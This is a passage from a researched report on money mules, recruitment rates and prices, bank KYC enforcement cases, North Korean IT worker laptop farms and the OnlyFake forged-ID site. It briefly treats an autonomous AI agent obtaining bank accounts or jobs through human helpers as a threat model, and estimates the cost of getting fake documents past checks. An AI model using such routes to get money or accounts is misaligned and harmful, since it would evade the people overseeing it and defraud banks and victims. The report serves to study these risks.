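### What firms could have noticed

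To detect a mule account, a firm has to look for signs that someone other than the customer is using it. The FCA's 2023 review found firms taking on several customers who shared a device or an address for no clear reason. Sharing a device is typical of customers who have sold their account details to a "mule herder", a person who controls many accounts at once. Families share devices too, so the FCA expects firms to ask for an explanation before treating these customers as mules. Checking for shared devices gives evidence of who controls the account, which a document or face check does not, and a firm can repeat it at every login.

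Some firms monitored only the money leaving accounts. This may identify a victim who is about to send their savings to a fraudster, but it often fails to identify the mule who receives the money until it has gone. Firms missed obvious patterns, such as large payments into new or long-dormant accounts followed by similar amounts going out. The 2025 review describes customers who received deposits close to or above their stated annual income soon after opening an account. Some firms had never asked customers about their income, so they could not make this comparison.

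Monitoring software did not always help firms find mules. Some firms relied heavily on machine learning, which needs a history of normal behaviour and so works poorly on new customers. Some analysts did not know why the software had raised an alert, and some closed alerts without recording a good reason. Firms with well-tuned systems identified mules quickly, so much of the problem lies in how firms run their monitoring. The reviews do not give the share of mules that the best firms catch.

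### Counts from other countries

Other countries count different things, and few publish anything as detailed as the FCA's survey. Irish banks reported that criminals laundered more than €7 million through mule accounts in 12 months, according to The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026). About the same amount left known mule accounts at Lloyds alone in eight weeks, though Britain has about 13 times as many people as Ireland. Both totals are far below the estimates of billions because they include only money that banks have traced to a mule.

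Police counts are much lower than bank counts. Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinates a yearly campaign against mules in more than 20 countries. Officers identified 18,351 mules in the 2021 campaign, 8,755 in 2022 and 10,759 between June and November 2023. In 2023, British firms closed about 17 accounts for every mule the European campaign identified. The number of mules in Europe is unlikely to have halved in 2022, so the yearly changes probably have more to do with how many cases the police took on.

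Singapore's police investigated more than 19,000 mules from 2020 to 2022, about one for every 300 residents. In India, the government's cybercrime centre had given banks details of more than 2.4 million "layer 1" mule accounts by late 2025. Layer 1 accounts receive money directly from victims, so the count excludes accounts further down the chain. Indian banks hold well over two billion deposit accounts, so the share is roughly one in a thousand. The rates for Britain, Singapore and India measure different things, although they look fairly similar. Britain's covers accounts closed in one year, Singapore's covers people investigated over three years, and India's is based on a running total of accounts, in a country where many account holders have several.

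The United States has no equivalent count. FinCEN's August 2025 analysis of Chinese money laundering networks, which often recruit mules, covers 137,153 reports that financial firms filed from 2020 to 2024. The reports describe about $312 billion in suspicious transactions, an average of more than $2 million each, which is far more than would pass through a typical mule's account in the Lloyds data. The networks also launder money through trade and property, and one report can cover many accounts and years of payments, so the total gives some idea of the scale of the business that uses mules but can't be converted into a number of mule accounts.

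## Surveys, recruitment experiments and prices: who lends or sells an account

Bank records leave out the people who turned a recruiter down, so they can't give q, the chance that an attempt to borrow a real person's account succeeds. Surveys and experiments give some idea of how many people would agree, and the prices that criminals pay suggest how hard those people are to find.

### What people think the law says

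In a survey that Cifas (2025) commissioned in May 2024, 22% of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 British adults said money muling was legal. Respondents were given descriptions of ten kinds of fraud and said whether each was reasonable, whether it was legal, and whether they or anyone they knew had done it in the past year. BioCatch's *Time the world learns about money mules*, a blog post from a company that sells fraud detection, argues that far fewer people would have called muling legal if the survey had asked about the origin of the money. But mules often don't know where the money comes from, so the question may be a fair test of how people would judge a real offer.

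The next wave, Cifas' *Fraud Behaviours Survey 2025* (2025), also reports 22%, but this time for people who thought muling was not illegal or were unsure. In its chart, 36% were sure muling was illegal, 36% thought it was illegal but weren't sure, 9% were sure it was legal and 7% didn't know. The missing 12% presumably thought it was legal but weren't sure. If so, about 21% thought muling was legal, much as in 2024, and another 7% had no opinion.

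According to the same survey, the share of people who call muling "reasonable" quadrupled, from 5% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. However, Cifas' *Is it okay to commit fraud?* (2021) put the 2021 figure at 16.6%, and the 2024 survey put that year's figure at 17%. On those numbers, acceptance rose by about a quarter between 2021 and 2025, and nearly all of the increase came in the last year.

People's answers also depend heavily on the kind of muling. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the polling firm Ipsos for Britain's Home Office, reports a poll of 2,233 people aged 16 to 75 about three fictional mules. Harry forwards money for someone he met online, and 61% of people recognised this as illegal. Aisha opens an account to handle payments for a new employer, which 41% thought was illegal. Olivia gives an organisation access to her account for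 £5,000 plus commission, which 37% thought was illegal and 36% thought was legal. Renting out an account gives a criminal the most control of the three, but the fewest people recognised it as a crime. Only 18% of people got all three right, and 12% of those aged 16 to 24.

### How many people say yes

Surveys about behaviour are more useful here, because someone who wrongly believes that lending an account is legal may still refuse to do it. *Millions of people in the UK are being drawn into bribery* (Gould, 2025) describes an anonymous survey of 1,000 British adults that a University of Surrey researcher co-wrote. For *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues asked young people in the Netherlands whether recruiters had ever approached them. *Young people lend their bank card*, an article from DNS Belgium, which runs the country's internet domain,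 reports survey results for young Belgians.

| People surveyed | Share whom someone had asked | Share who agreed, or would |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults | 11% in the past year | 7% did it |
| UK adults aged 18 to 40 | 22% in the past year | 13% did it |
| Young people in the Netherlands | Almost 10% at some point | Under 1% admitted doing it |
| Young people in Belgium | 10% | 16% of those aged 16 to 30 would lend their card and PIN for money |

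The British and Dutch surveys found fairly similar numbers of people approached by recruiters, but different acceptance rates. About 64% of those approached accepted in the British survey, compared with roughly one in ten at most in the Dutch one. Using the same formula as for the shopping count, a recruiter would need to ask between one and two people on average at the British rate, and ten or more at the Dutch rate.

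The British figure is probably too high. It would mean that about 3.7 million adults moved suspect money in a year, more than 15 times the number of suspected mule accounts that British firms closed in 2025. The researchers asked about receiving and transferring funds for other people, which could include passing on a cousin's share of a holiday bill. The Dutch figure is probably too low, because it relies on people admitting to a crime.

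Neither figure measures q directly. The surveys count people rather than requests, so someone who refused four times and then agreed counts as one success and no failures. Recruiters also choose whom to ask, so a stranger who asked people at random would succeed less often.

### Fake recruitment adverts

Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, ran fake recruitment adverts on Instagram so that they did not have to rely on confessions. The adverts imitated those of real recruiters and targeted Dutch users aged 18 to 25. Each advert invited people to earn money with their bank card and added one of three lines, saying that they would soon have thousands, that others had done it before, or that it was completely legal. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that the advert was part of an awareness campaign. Instagram would not let the researchers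 assign individuals at random, so they randomly assigned postcode areas to the versions of the advert.

The first campaign aimed to reach as many people as possible and showed each of them an advert once. Of the 55,160 users reached, 136 (0.25%) clicked. The second aimed for clicks and had no limit on repeat views, and 770 of 37,803 users (2.04%) clicked. They saw an advert about four times on average, and each view was about twice as likely to lead to a click as in the first campaign, probably because Instagram's software learned whom to target. The promises of wealth and legality worked better than the claim that other people had done it.

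Bekkers and colleagues suggest that about 1% of young Instagram users are interested in earning money this way. They get this by dividing all the clicks by all the users, but the result depends on how many people each campaign reached, so it isn't a good estimate for young people in general. They also couldn't tell why anyone clicked. Some people may have been curious, and a few may have been bots. But the adverts came from strangers, and the same offer from a friend might have attracted more interest.

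The experiment also gives a rough idea of what recruitment costs. The second campaign cost €4,583, or €5.95 for each person who clicked. The first cost €1,684 and drew clicks from 136 people, which is about €12 each, although the paper reports €0.08. If one in 20 of those who clicked handed over an account (an invented figure), the advertising would cost between €120 and €250 per account.

A criminal might struggle to run paid adverts for long. In an earlier pilot in the Dutch city of Haarlem, Facebook, which owns Instagram, blocked the researchers' adverts three times. The adverts still reached 8,741 accounts of people aged 13 to 24 in nine days, and 257 of them (2.9%) clicked (Schiks, Bekkers and Leukfeldt, 2021, *Naar een interventie tegen geldezels*).

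The pilot also compared two kinds of warning. One page told visitors that lending out a bank card was a crime and described the consequences, while the other offered help with money problems and finding an honest job. Visitors behaved much the same on both, staying for about six seconds, and only about a third scrolled down. This suggests that most people who respond to such an advert will barely read a warning. The researchers had no comparison group without a warning and did not follow anyone up, so the pilot can't show whether a warning makes people refuse a real offer.

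### How recruiters find people

Adverts may not be the main way people are recruited. Jeffreson and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who had said they would move money in hypothetical situations. Of these, 99 said they had done it, for a total of 251 occasions or requests. In 80% of cases the request came from a friend, partner or relative, although some of the friends and partners were people they knew only online. Complete strangers made 6% of the requests. About three quarters of the cases involved a bank account the person already had, which fits the Lloyds finding that most mule accounts were more than a year old.

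These percentages are only a rough guide. Email invitations went to 150,000 members of the panel of Roots Research, which hosted the survey, and respondents were self-selected. Some may have been fraud victims who misunderstood the questions.

Police files show a similar mixture of personal contact and social media. Leukfeldt and Kleemans (2019), in *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention*, analysed 112 statements by mules from 14 Dutch investigations into phishing and malware networks. Some mules said that network members approached them in their own neighbourhood, sometimes every day, and that this seemed normal to them. Some refused at first and agreed later. According to *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime*, criminals also found helpers on Telegram and Snapchat, and some helpers contacted the criminals first.

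A refusal does a recruiter little harm, so they can keep asking. A teenager who says no to an acquaintance will probably not report it to anyone, whereas a bank that rejects a false document may put the applicant on a fraud register. If someone has an independent 5% chance of agreeing each time, and a recruiter asks once a week for 13 weeks, the chance that the person agrees at least once is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. The real figure would be lower, since someone who has refused 12 times is probably less likely than average to agree the next time.

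Online recruiters can also ask many more people. *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime* found that recruiters on social media were less selective than those who approached people in person. In *Recruiting money mules on instagram*, Bekkers and Leukfeldt studied 43 Dutch accounts that were probably recruiting mules. Most accounts displayed cash and expensive accessories, and most recruiters waited for interested people to contact them.

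### What an account costs

Prices depend on whether the criminal pays for each transfer or buys control of the account. A security expert quoted in eWeek's *Inside Cyber-Crime Money Mule Operations* (around 2010) put the usual commission at about 10% of each transaction. One British mule interviewed for the Home Office study received £500 for moving £2,000, or 25%. FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30* reports BioCatch's claim that Australian gangs pay AU$500, roughly £250, for unrestricted use of an account.

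The 10% commission equals the AU$500 flat fee if an account handles AU$5,000 before the bank closes it. If the account handles AU$50,000, the flat fee is only 1% of the money moved. The AU$500 figure is weak evidence of a typical price because it comes from a company that sells mule detection, and FF News does not report how many sales it reflects.

Many mules are not paid. In the Home Office survey, 32% of respondents had moved money as a favour within the past five years. One interviewee moved £300,000 in a single transaction and turned down the payment offered. A low price therefore does not always mean that many people are willing to commit a crime for money, since some mules think they are helping a friend.

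Criminals can also buy laundering as a service. In October 2025 FinCEN cut off the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, from the US financial system. The group's businesses had included an online marketplace popular with scammers and money launderers. FinCEN had found that the group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. This total suggests heavy demand for laundering, but it does not show what an individual account cost.

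### The argument that mules are scarce

Florêncio and Herley, two Microsoft researchers, argue in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that willing account holders are much harder to get than these prices suggest. They start from the protection that US law gives consumers when someone steals their banking password. A bank can usually trace and reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. The thief therefore sends the money to a mule, who forwards it in a way that can't be reversed, such as a cash transfer abroad. When the bank reverses the first payment, it takes the money back from the mule's account. The thief has in effect stolen from the mule, as they also argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

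A stolen password is therefore worth little without a mule. If criminals have C stolen passwords and M mules, each of whom can handle k thefts before getting caught, the number of successful thefts is at most the smaller of C and kM. With a million passwords and 10,000 mules who can each handle two thefts, criminals can carry out at most 20,000. Another 1,000 mules would allow 2,000 more thefts, but extra passwords would allow none. Florêncio and Herley think this explains why stolen passwords sell so cheaply.

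According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses. This is a good objection to the claim that mules bear the losses, because business accounts lacked the protection that consumers had, but it does not affect the claim that mules are scarce, since a thief who robs a business still needs somewhere to send the money. The scarcity argument also applies to British payment fraud, where the victim sends the money and the criminal must move it on before the bank can act.

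Later counts of mules do not show whether they are hard to recruit. British firms close more than 200,000 suspected mule accounts a year, and SecurityBrief UK reports that one year's closures were about 0.31% of all personal accounts. In 2024, 257 institutions that use BioCatch's software found nearly two million mule accounts. These numbers are large, but criminals may want many more accounts. eWeek reports that the number of websites recruiting mules rose from 34 in December 2007 to 591 two years later. This could mean either that recruiters were struggling to find people or that recruitment had become easy.

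Prices are a better test of whether mules are scarce. If mules were the only thing in short supply, thieves should compete for them until their pay took up most of the stolen money. A 10% commission is far too low for that, unless someone else, such as a middleman who recruits and manages mules, takes the difference. Mules who don't know they are helping a thief, the kind Florêncio and Herley describe, are also in no position to bargain. The low prices are therefore evidence against a shortage of people who knowingly sell their accounts, but recruiters who can reliably deceive people may still be scarce.

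Scarcity also depends on how many accounts a criminal needs. A gang that uses up 1,000 accounts a month could run short even when someone who needs only one can buy it for a few hundred pounds. An AI agent acting on its own might need very few, although whether it could recruit their owners is a separate question.

### Deceived, knowing and coerced mules

The Home Office study distinguishes mules who know they are moving illegal money, those who ignore obvious warning signs and those who have no idea. It also describes people whose partners or local gangs forced them to take part. All of them could pass an identity check honestly, but warnings and penalties affect them differently.

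Deceived mules should benefit most from warnings, because many would refuse if they understood the request. All nine mules interviewed by Jeffreson and colleagues had been deceived. One had researched how contractors are paid but not whether the company was real. Another checked the company and found nothing wrong, because the criminals had copied a legitimate firm's website. Warnings about strangers also won't help with the many requests that come from friends and relatives. The threat of prison can't deter someone who doesn't know they are committing a crime, but closing the account still stops the money from moving through it.

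People who knowingly sell their accounts already understand at least part of the information in a warning. Penalties are more likely to deter them, if they expect to get caught. In the Home Office survey, 30% of those who had moved money reported no consequences. One police officer told the researchers that young people worried less about a criminal record than about being unable to get a phone contract. British police sometimes give first offenders a "cease and desist" notice, warning that they may be prosecuted if they do it again. Officers consider the notices effective, but the study calls for research on whether people who receive them reoffend.

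Coerced mules may know what they are doing and still be unable to stop. One woman moved money for an abusive partner and stopped only when she fled the relationship. The threat of prosecution or a closed account gives someone in her position a reason not to ask the bank for help. Survey respondents suggested that banks offer a discreet way to refuse a transaction, such as a password that signals distress.

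## Court and enforcement cases

Mules and forged documents are useful only if a firm's controls let them through. Outsiders can seldom find out why controls failed, but regulators and prosecutors can demand a firm's emails, customer files and alert records, so their findings are the best evidence of how this happens. Most of these findings come from settlements or guilty pleas, so the firms accepted the facts but no court tested them at trial.

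The table summarises three cases against banks. It draws on the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) for TD Bank's guilty pleas, and on the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling and *Final Notice* (2025) to Monzo for the British cases.

| Bank | Period | Main failures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank, United States | January 2014 to October 2023 | Most payments unmonitored; staff helped launderers | $1.89 billion |
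| Starling, Britain | December 2019 to November 2023 | Almost no sanctions screening of customers; 54,359 accounts opened in breach of a restriction | £29.0 million |
| Monzo, Britain | October 2018 to June 2022 | Addresses unchecked; thin customer records; 33,039 accounts opened in breach of a restriction | £21.1 million |

TD Bank also settled with other US authorities, which brought its total to about $3 billion, according to ICIJ. Both British banks got a 30% discount for settling.

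### Implausible details

Monzo, an app-based bank, opened accounts for people who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. The bank's policy was to serve only people living in Britain. Its software accepted only British postcodes, but for almost all of the period from October 2018 to August 2020 Monzo did not require proof that applicants lived where they claimed. It did compare a video selfie with a photo ID, so many of these customers may have given their real names.

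Monzo had dropped its address check in early 2019 because it thought the check was a poor indicator of criminality. About 20% of its existing customers had failed it, as had 47% of those the bank then considered higher-risk. These figures suggest that the check was informative. By Bayes' rule,

P(higher-risk | failed) / P(higher-risk) = P(failed | higher-risk) / P(failed) = 0.47 / 0.20 = 2.35.

A customer who failed was therefore more than twice as likely as the average customer to be higher-risk. But a bank that rejected everyone who failed would have lost a fifth of its customers, most of them probably honest, and still accepted 53% of the higher-risk group. Monzo brought the check back in July 2020. By then it was worried that the lack of a check had attracted criminals.

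Monzo was also slow to use the Cifas fraud register. In August 2018 it compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with the register, and 8.72% matched, which Cifas considered a high rate. Monzo's board did not approve membership until March 2020. The bank then introduced a check for people who have misused accounts in their own names, including known mules. By January 2021 about 53,600 customers had failed it, and Monzo planned to close the accounts of more than half of them.

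An independent reviewer that the FCA had required Monzo to appoint found that the bank had taken on 4,213 of its active customers more than once. Two had returned after Monzo removed them over suspected financial crime, and the bank's records rated both "No Risk Identified".

### Checks that fell behind growth

Starling, another app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. A senior FCA official called its sanctions screening "shockingly lax". From July 2017, a wrong setting made the software compare customers only with sanctioned people who had British citizenship or residency. These were 39 of the 3,088 people on the official list, about 1.3%.

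Starling discovered the error in January 2023, when an internal review found that the system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. The bank had no formal procedure for testing whether the screening worked, and with so few names to match, it could easily take a lack of alerts to mean that it had no sanctioned customers. After fixing the setting, Starling rescreened all 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts. The FCA reports that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account. The known harm was much smaller than one might expect from a control that was almost useless for five and a half years.

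Starling had also promised the FCA in September 2021 that it would stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. It then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 of them. Consultants later found that managers had not mentioned the restriction to the engineers responsible for changing the software. The customers included 294 people whom Starling had previously removed for financial crime reasons, 161 of whom had been the subject of a suspicious activity report. "High-risk" is a broad category that also includes politicians and their relatives, so most of the 49,183 may have done nothing wrong.

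The FCA calculated that Starling earned £900,000 from these customers, or about £18 each. With so little money at stake, disorganisation is a better explanation than greed. Monzo had accepted a similar restriction in August 2020 and broke it too, opening 33,039 accounts by June 2022, of which 26,325 were for high-risk customers. The FCA blames technical flaws and human error. Both banks had agreed to their restrictions and were under the regulator's scrutiny when they broke them.

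Some firms grew with little identity checking. The crypto exchange Binance pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. For years it had let customers open accounts with little more than an email address, so evidence about how often software detects forged passports does not apply to those accounts.

### Payments and alerts that went unreviewed

TD Bank was the tenth-largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries American salaries and bill payments. The bank added no new monitoring rules from 2014 until late 2022, even though regulators and its own auditors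 repeatedly warned it about the system. Executives had ordered that the budget not grow from year to year, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm".

Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, equal to less than 0.004% of the unmonitored volume. Other laundering may have gone undetected in the rest, because unmonitored payments produce no alerts and investigators have fewer ways of finding it. Missing software can't be blamed for the whole $670 million, since the largest network deposited cash at the counter, where staff could see it.

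TD Bank did not always stop transactions after it noticed a problem. More than $5 billion moved through accounts it had already decided to close. A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell company accounts over two years before the bank reported it.

In the first half of 2019, 45% of Monzo's payment-monitoring alerts ended as "undecided", meaning that the reviewer saw something unusual but could not explain a clear suspicion of crime. The system did not record which payment had set off an alert, so reviewers had to work that out. The independent reviewer later examined 30 cases that staff had not escalated and concluded that staff should have escalated eight of them. If those 30 were typical, the true share of unescalated cases that staff should have escalated was probably between 12% and 46%, a range too wide to serve as a failure rate.

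Monzo did not ask new customers about their jobs or why they wanted an account, and it expected monitoring to compensate for asking them very little. But without those answers, reviewers could not easily tell whether a payment was out of character. Suppose the opening check misses 30% of criminals and monitoring misses 30% of those who get in. If the two work independently, 9% of criminals escape both. If monitoring misses 60% because the opening check collected so little information, 18% escape both.

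### Bribed staff

A money-laundering network that deposited cash at TD Bank put more than $470 million into nominee accounts between January 2018 and February 2021. It gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its transactions. The employees received about 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered, while a mule on the usual 10% commission would receive $100. Banks must report large cash deposits and identify the person who brings in the money, but TD Bank's reports left that person out.

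In another scheme, five employees worked with launderers who deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. The employees issued dozens of cards and helped launder about $39 million. The sums given for the three schemes add up to about $629 million, and the rest of the $670 million total may be money the Colombian network moved without those employees.

A bank employee who helps criminals can defeat several controls at once by opening the account, handing over the card and leaving a name out of a report, and the bank's records will still look complete. The case includes only employees who accepted the gift cards, so it does not show that bank employees in general would take such small bribes. TD Bank had also told branches to stop filing internal reports on some suspicious customers.

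### North Korean IT workers

The North Korean government sends IT workers to countries such as China and Russia, where they take remote jobs with foreign companies. US sanctions bar American companies from knowingly hiring them. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) summarises the Treasury's account that the workers use stolen identities, forged documents and invented personas, and that the government takes most of their wages. The Treasury estimates that this has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for North Korea's weapons programmes. These workers are the closest human parallel to an AI agent because they are skilled but cannot use their own names.

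The schemes need people in other countries. Someone supplies an American identity, and the worker uses it to apply for a job. The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home in the United States. A local helper keeps the laptop switched on, and the worker connects to it from abroad. Prosecutors call a house full of these machines a "laptop farm". The wages then have to reach the worker and the North Korean government.

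Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean tech workers from her home in Arizona. According to Fortune (2025), she looked after the laptops, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms. Lyngaas (2026) reports that the scheme affected 300 US companies and compromised the identities of 60 Americans. Prosecutors put its revenue at more than $17 million. Chapman charged the workers $176,850 for her help, or about 1% of that. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

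Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, supplied identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. The Hacker News' *Ukrainian National Sentenced to 5 Years in North Korea IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that he ran a website where customers could buy or rent stolen or borrowed identities, and that he managed as many as 871 of them. He also paid people in three states to host laptops, one of which went to Chapman's house.

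The success rate of Didenko's identities may differ from 5% (40 employers divided by 871 identities) because one identity could have served several employers and others may never have been used. Nobody has published how many job applications failed.

Didenko helped his customers to receive their pay through money transmitters, firms that transfer money without offering ordinary bank accounts, and to send it on to banks abroad. The customers did not need to pass an identity check at a US bank, so the strength of those checks hardly mattered, although money transmitters have AML duties too.

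In New Jersey, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up front companies that made remote IT workers look like legitimate American staff. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the scheme used at least 80 stolen identities, placed workers with more than 100 employers and brought in over $5 million in revenue. One worker stole export-controlled data from a defence contractor in California. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that staffing agencies were increasingly vouching for such workers without knowing who they were. An employer that relies on an agency's background check may do little checking of its own.

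Matthew Knoot in Tennessee and Erick Prince in New York ran smaller laptop farms. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* gives their combined totals. HR Dive reported the Wangs' sentences.

| Helpers | US employers | Revenue | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 300 | Over $17 million | 102 months |
| Didenko | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
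| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Knoot and Prince | Almost 70 | $1.2 million | 18 months each |

Revenue averaged roughly $50,000 per employer in the Wang case and less than $20,000 in the Knoot and Prince cases. These were salaries of an ordinary size, paid by real companies for work that somebody did, so a bank looking for unusual payments would have little reason to question them unless one helper's account received wages in several people's names.

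Prosecutions have become frequent. The Justice Department (2026) announced the sentencing of three more helpers in Georgia in March, and it said Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth US laptop farmers sentenced in five months. In the newest cases, on 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Agents had carried out operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The schemes affected more than 70 American companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026). These are still accusations, and the number of suspected farms may fall as investigators examine the devices.

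On 28 October the Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and one organisation, accusing some of them of moving the workers' earnings. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that two Russians each laundered about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company. For one of them, Vitold Obertas, Newsroom America instead reports nearly $2 million in crypto conversions and at least $1.25 million in other currency transactions. A middleman like this could open accounts under his own name. Once he is on a sanctions list, name screening should catch him if the firm screens against the whole list.

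### How the worker schemes came to light

Much of the published evidence is physical. Agents raided Chapman's home in 2023, and the Texas operations also targeted places where helpers kept laptops. The authorities seized Didenko's website in May 2024 and redirected its visitors to the FBI, according to Help Net Security's *Man gets five years for aiding North Korean IT employment scam* (2026). Polish police arrested him later in 2024. An FBI official said cooperation with private companies was central to the October 2026 cases.

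Stolen identities, unlike synthetic ones, belong to real people who may complain. In Didenko's case, much of the income was reported under the names of the Americans whose identities he had sold, so they could have received tax demands for wages they had not earned.

Investigators have probably found only a minority of the schemes. The revenue figures for Chapman, the Wangs, and Knoot and Prince add up to about $23 million, which is about 12% of $200 million, the lowest reading of the Treasury's "hundreds of millions". Including other prosecutions would raise that share. The cases also over-represent schemes with a helper in the United States, because American agents can search the helper's house but usually can't reach the workers.

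The employers in these cases were not banks, and KYC rules do not govern how a software company hires programmers, so the cases are weak evidence about how often bank checks accept false identities. They are much stronger evidence that people who cannot use their own names can earn money at hundreds of companies for years if they have marketable skills and can find helpers.

### OnlyFake

Prosecutors also charged Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian who ran OnlyFake, a website that sold realistic pictures of fake identity documents. The Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes fake driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers used the pictures to get around KYC checks at banks and crypto exchanges. Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that North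 Korean IT workers had been among the users.

OnlyFake generated at least 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, and Cox reports a price of $15 each. Selling 10,000 at that price would bring in $150,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site. That amount would pay for 80,000 documents, and more with the site's bulk discounts, so the real number may have been several times the official minimum.

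The case does not show how many of the documents passed a check, but even at $15 per fake, a document check that accepts very few fakes makes fraud more expensive. If a check accepts a fraction p of fakes, getting one past it would cost a customer $15/p on average, by the same formula as the shopping count. That is about $110 for the most lenient system in the 2025 government tests, which accepted 13.8% of fakes, and about $1,700 for Microblink's, which accepted 0.88%. The laboratory's fakes may have been better or worse than OnlyFake's, and a customer would also have to get past the face and liveness checks.

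Nazarenko faced up to 15 years in prison. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Imitators of the site had appeared by then, and Cox reports that the FBI shut some of them down.

### Failures that never become cases

A proven case shows that a failure happened, and usually how, which is enough to refute a claim that it could not happen. Like other records of detected fraud, it cannot show how often such failures happen.

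The cases are also unrepresentative. Authorities can act only on failures they discover, so a count of cases understates how many firms fail. But they tend to punish only serious failures, so the firms in these cases probably had worse controls than average. The FCA noted when it fined Monzo that this was its tenth fine in four years for a bank's financial crime controls. If the regulator discovers one in four serious failures and fines half of the banks involved (both figures are invented), ten fines imply 80 serious failures, compared with ten if it discovers and fines them all.

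The FCA's 2021 review of newer banks comes closer to giving a failure rate, because the regulator chose the banks before it knew what it would find. The review covered six banks with more than eight million customers in total, and most of the banks did not ask customers about their income and occupation. At least two of the six, Starling and Monzo, later received fines. The FCA chose this kind of bank because the government had warned that quick account opening might attract criminals, so the result should not be applied to banks in general.

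Enforcement also takes years. FCA cases that closed in 2023/24 had taken 42 months on average, and the failures were often older. Monzo restored its address check five years before the fine, and by November 2024 it had carried out all of the independent reviewer's recommendations. The FCA lifted its last restrictions on Monzo in February 2025.

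## How much criminal money is stopped, frozen or recovered

Banks and police publish figures for the money they block, freeze or recover. A bank can block a fraudulent payment before it leaves the victim's account, or freeze the money after it reaches the recipient's. Courts can confiscate what criminals have kept. The published success rates range from 70% for blocked payments to about 1% for confiscation, largely because they are percentages of very different totals.

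### Prevented fraud

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, puts losses to payment fraud at £1.28 billion in 2025. About £703 million was unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, and £576 million was authorised push payment fraud. Banks prevented another £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 attempted, counting attempts as the amount prevented plus the amount lost.

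UK Finance's figure of £1.68 billion in prevented fraud probably overstates what the controls saved. Suppose a thief tries a stolen card for £500 at five shops, and the bank declines four of the payments. If the bank counts each declined payment at its full value, it has prevented £2,000 and lost £500, a rate of 80%. But if the card had only £1,000 of credit left before the first payment, the thief could have taken at most another £500, so the controls saved no more than that. UK Finance counts a case only when someone loses money, so its case totals don't show how many attempts make up the £1.68 billion.

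The amount of fraud prevented also does not reliably show whether controls are improving. In online, telephone and mobile banking, banks prevented 10% less fraud in 2025 than in 2024 because criminals attempted less, but the share of attempted fraud that banks stopped rose from 65% to 70%.

About four fifths of the prevented fraud was on payment cards, much of which involves criminals buying things with stolen card details. Declining such a purchase protects the customer but does not test whether a criminal can open or borrow an account. The 70p figure also excludes authorised fraud, the kind that depends most on mule accounts.

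Cifas says its members prevented £2.4 billion of fraud losses in 2025, about £5,400 for each of the 444,000 cases they recorded, but it does not explain the calculation in its announcement. Any such figure depends on assumptions about how much the fraudster would have taken and whether he went elsewhere. If a fraudster who wants one £5,000 loan applies to four lenders and three refuse, those three could claim to have prevented £15,000 of losses, even though he got the loan from the fourth. Banks can belong to both organisations, so adding the £2.4 billion to the £1.68 billion would count some fraud twice.

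Police forces also estimate how much they save victims by warning them. According to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, agents notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and saved them an estimated $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Since 78% of them did not know they were being scammed, many would probably have kept paying, but nobody can observe how much.

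### Freezing stolen money

Estimates of frozen money are more reliable because the money is in an identifiable account. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer, the FBI's recovery team can ask the recipient's bank to freeze the money. If the money has moved and the team knows where, it asks the next bank too. For transfers abroad, the team works with FinCEN and foreign police.

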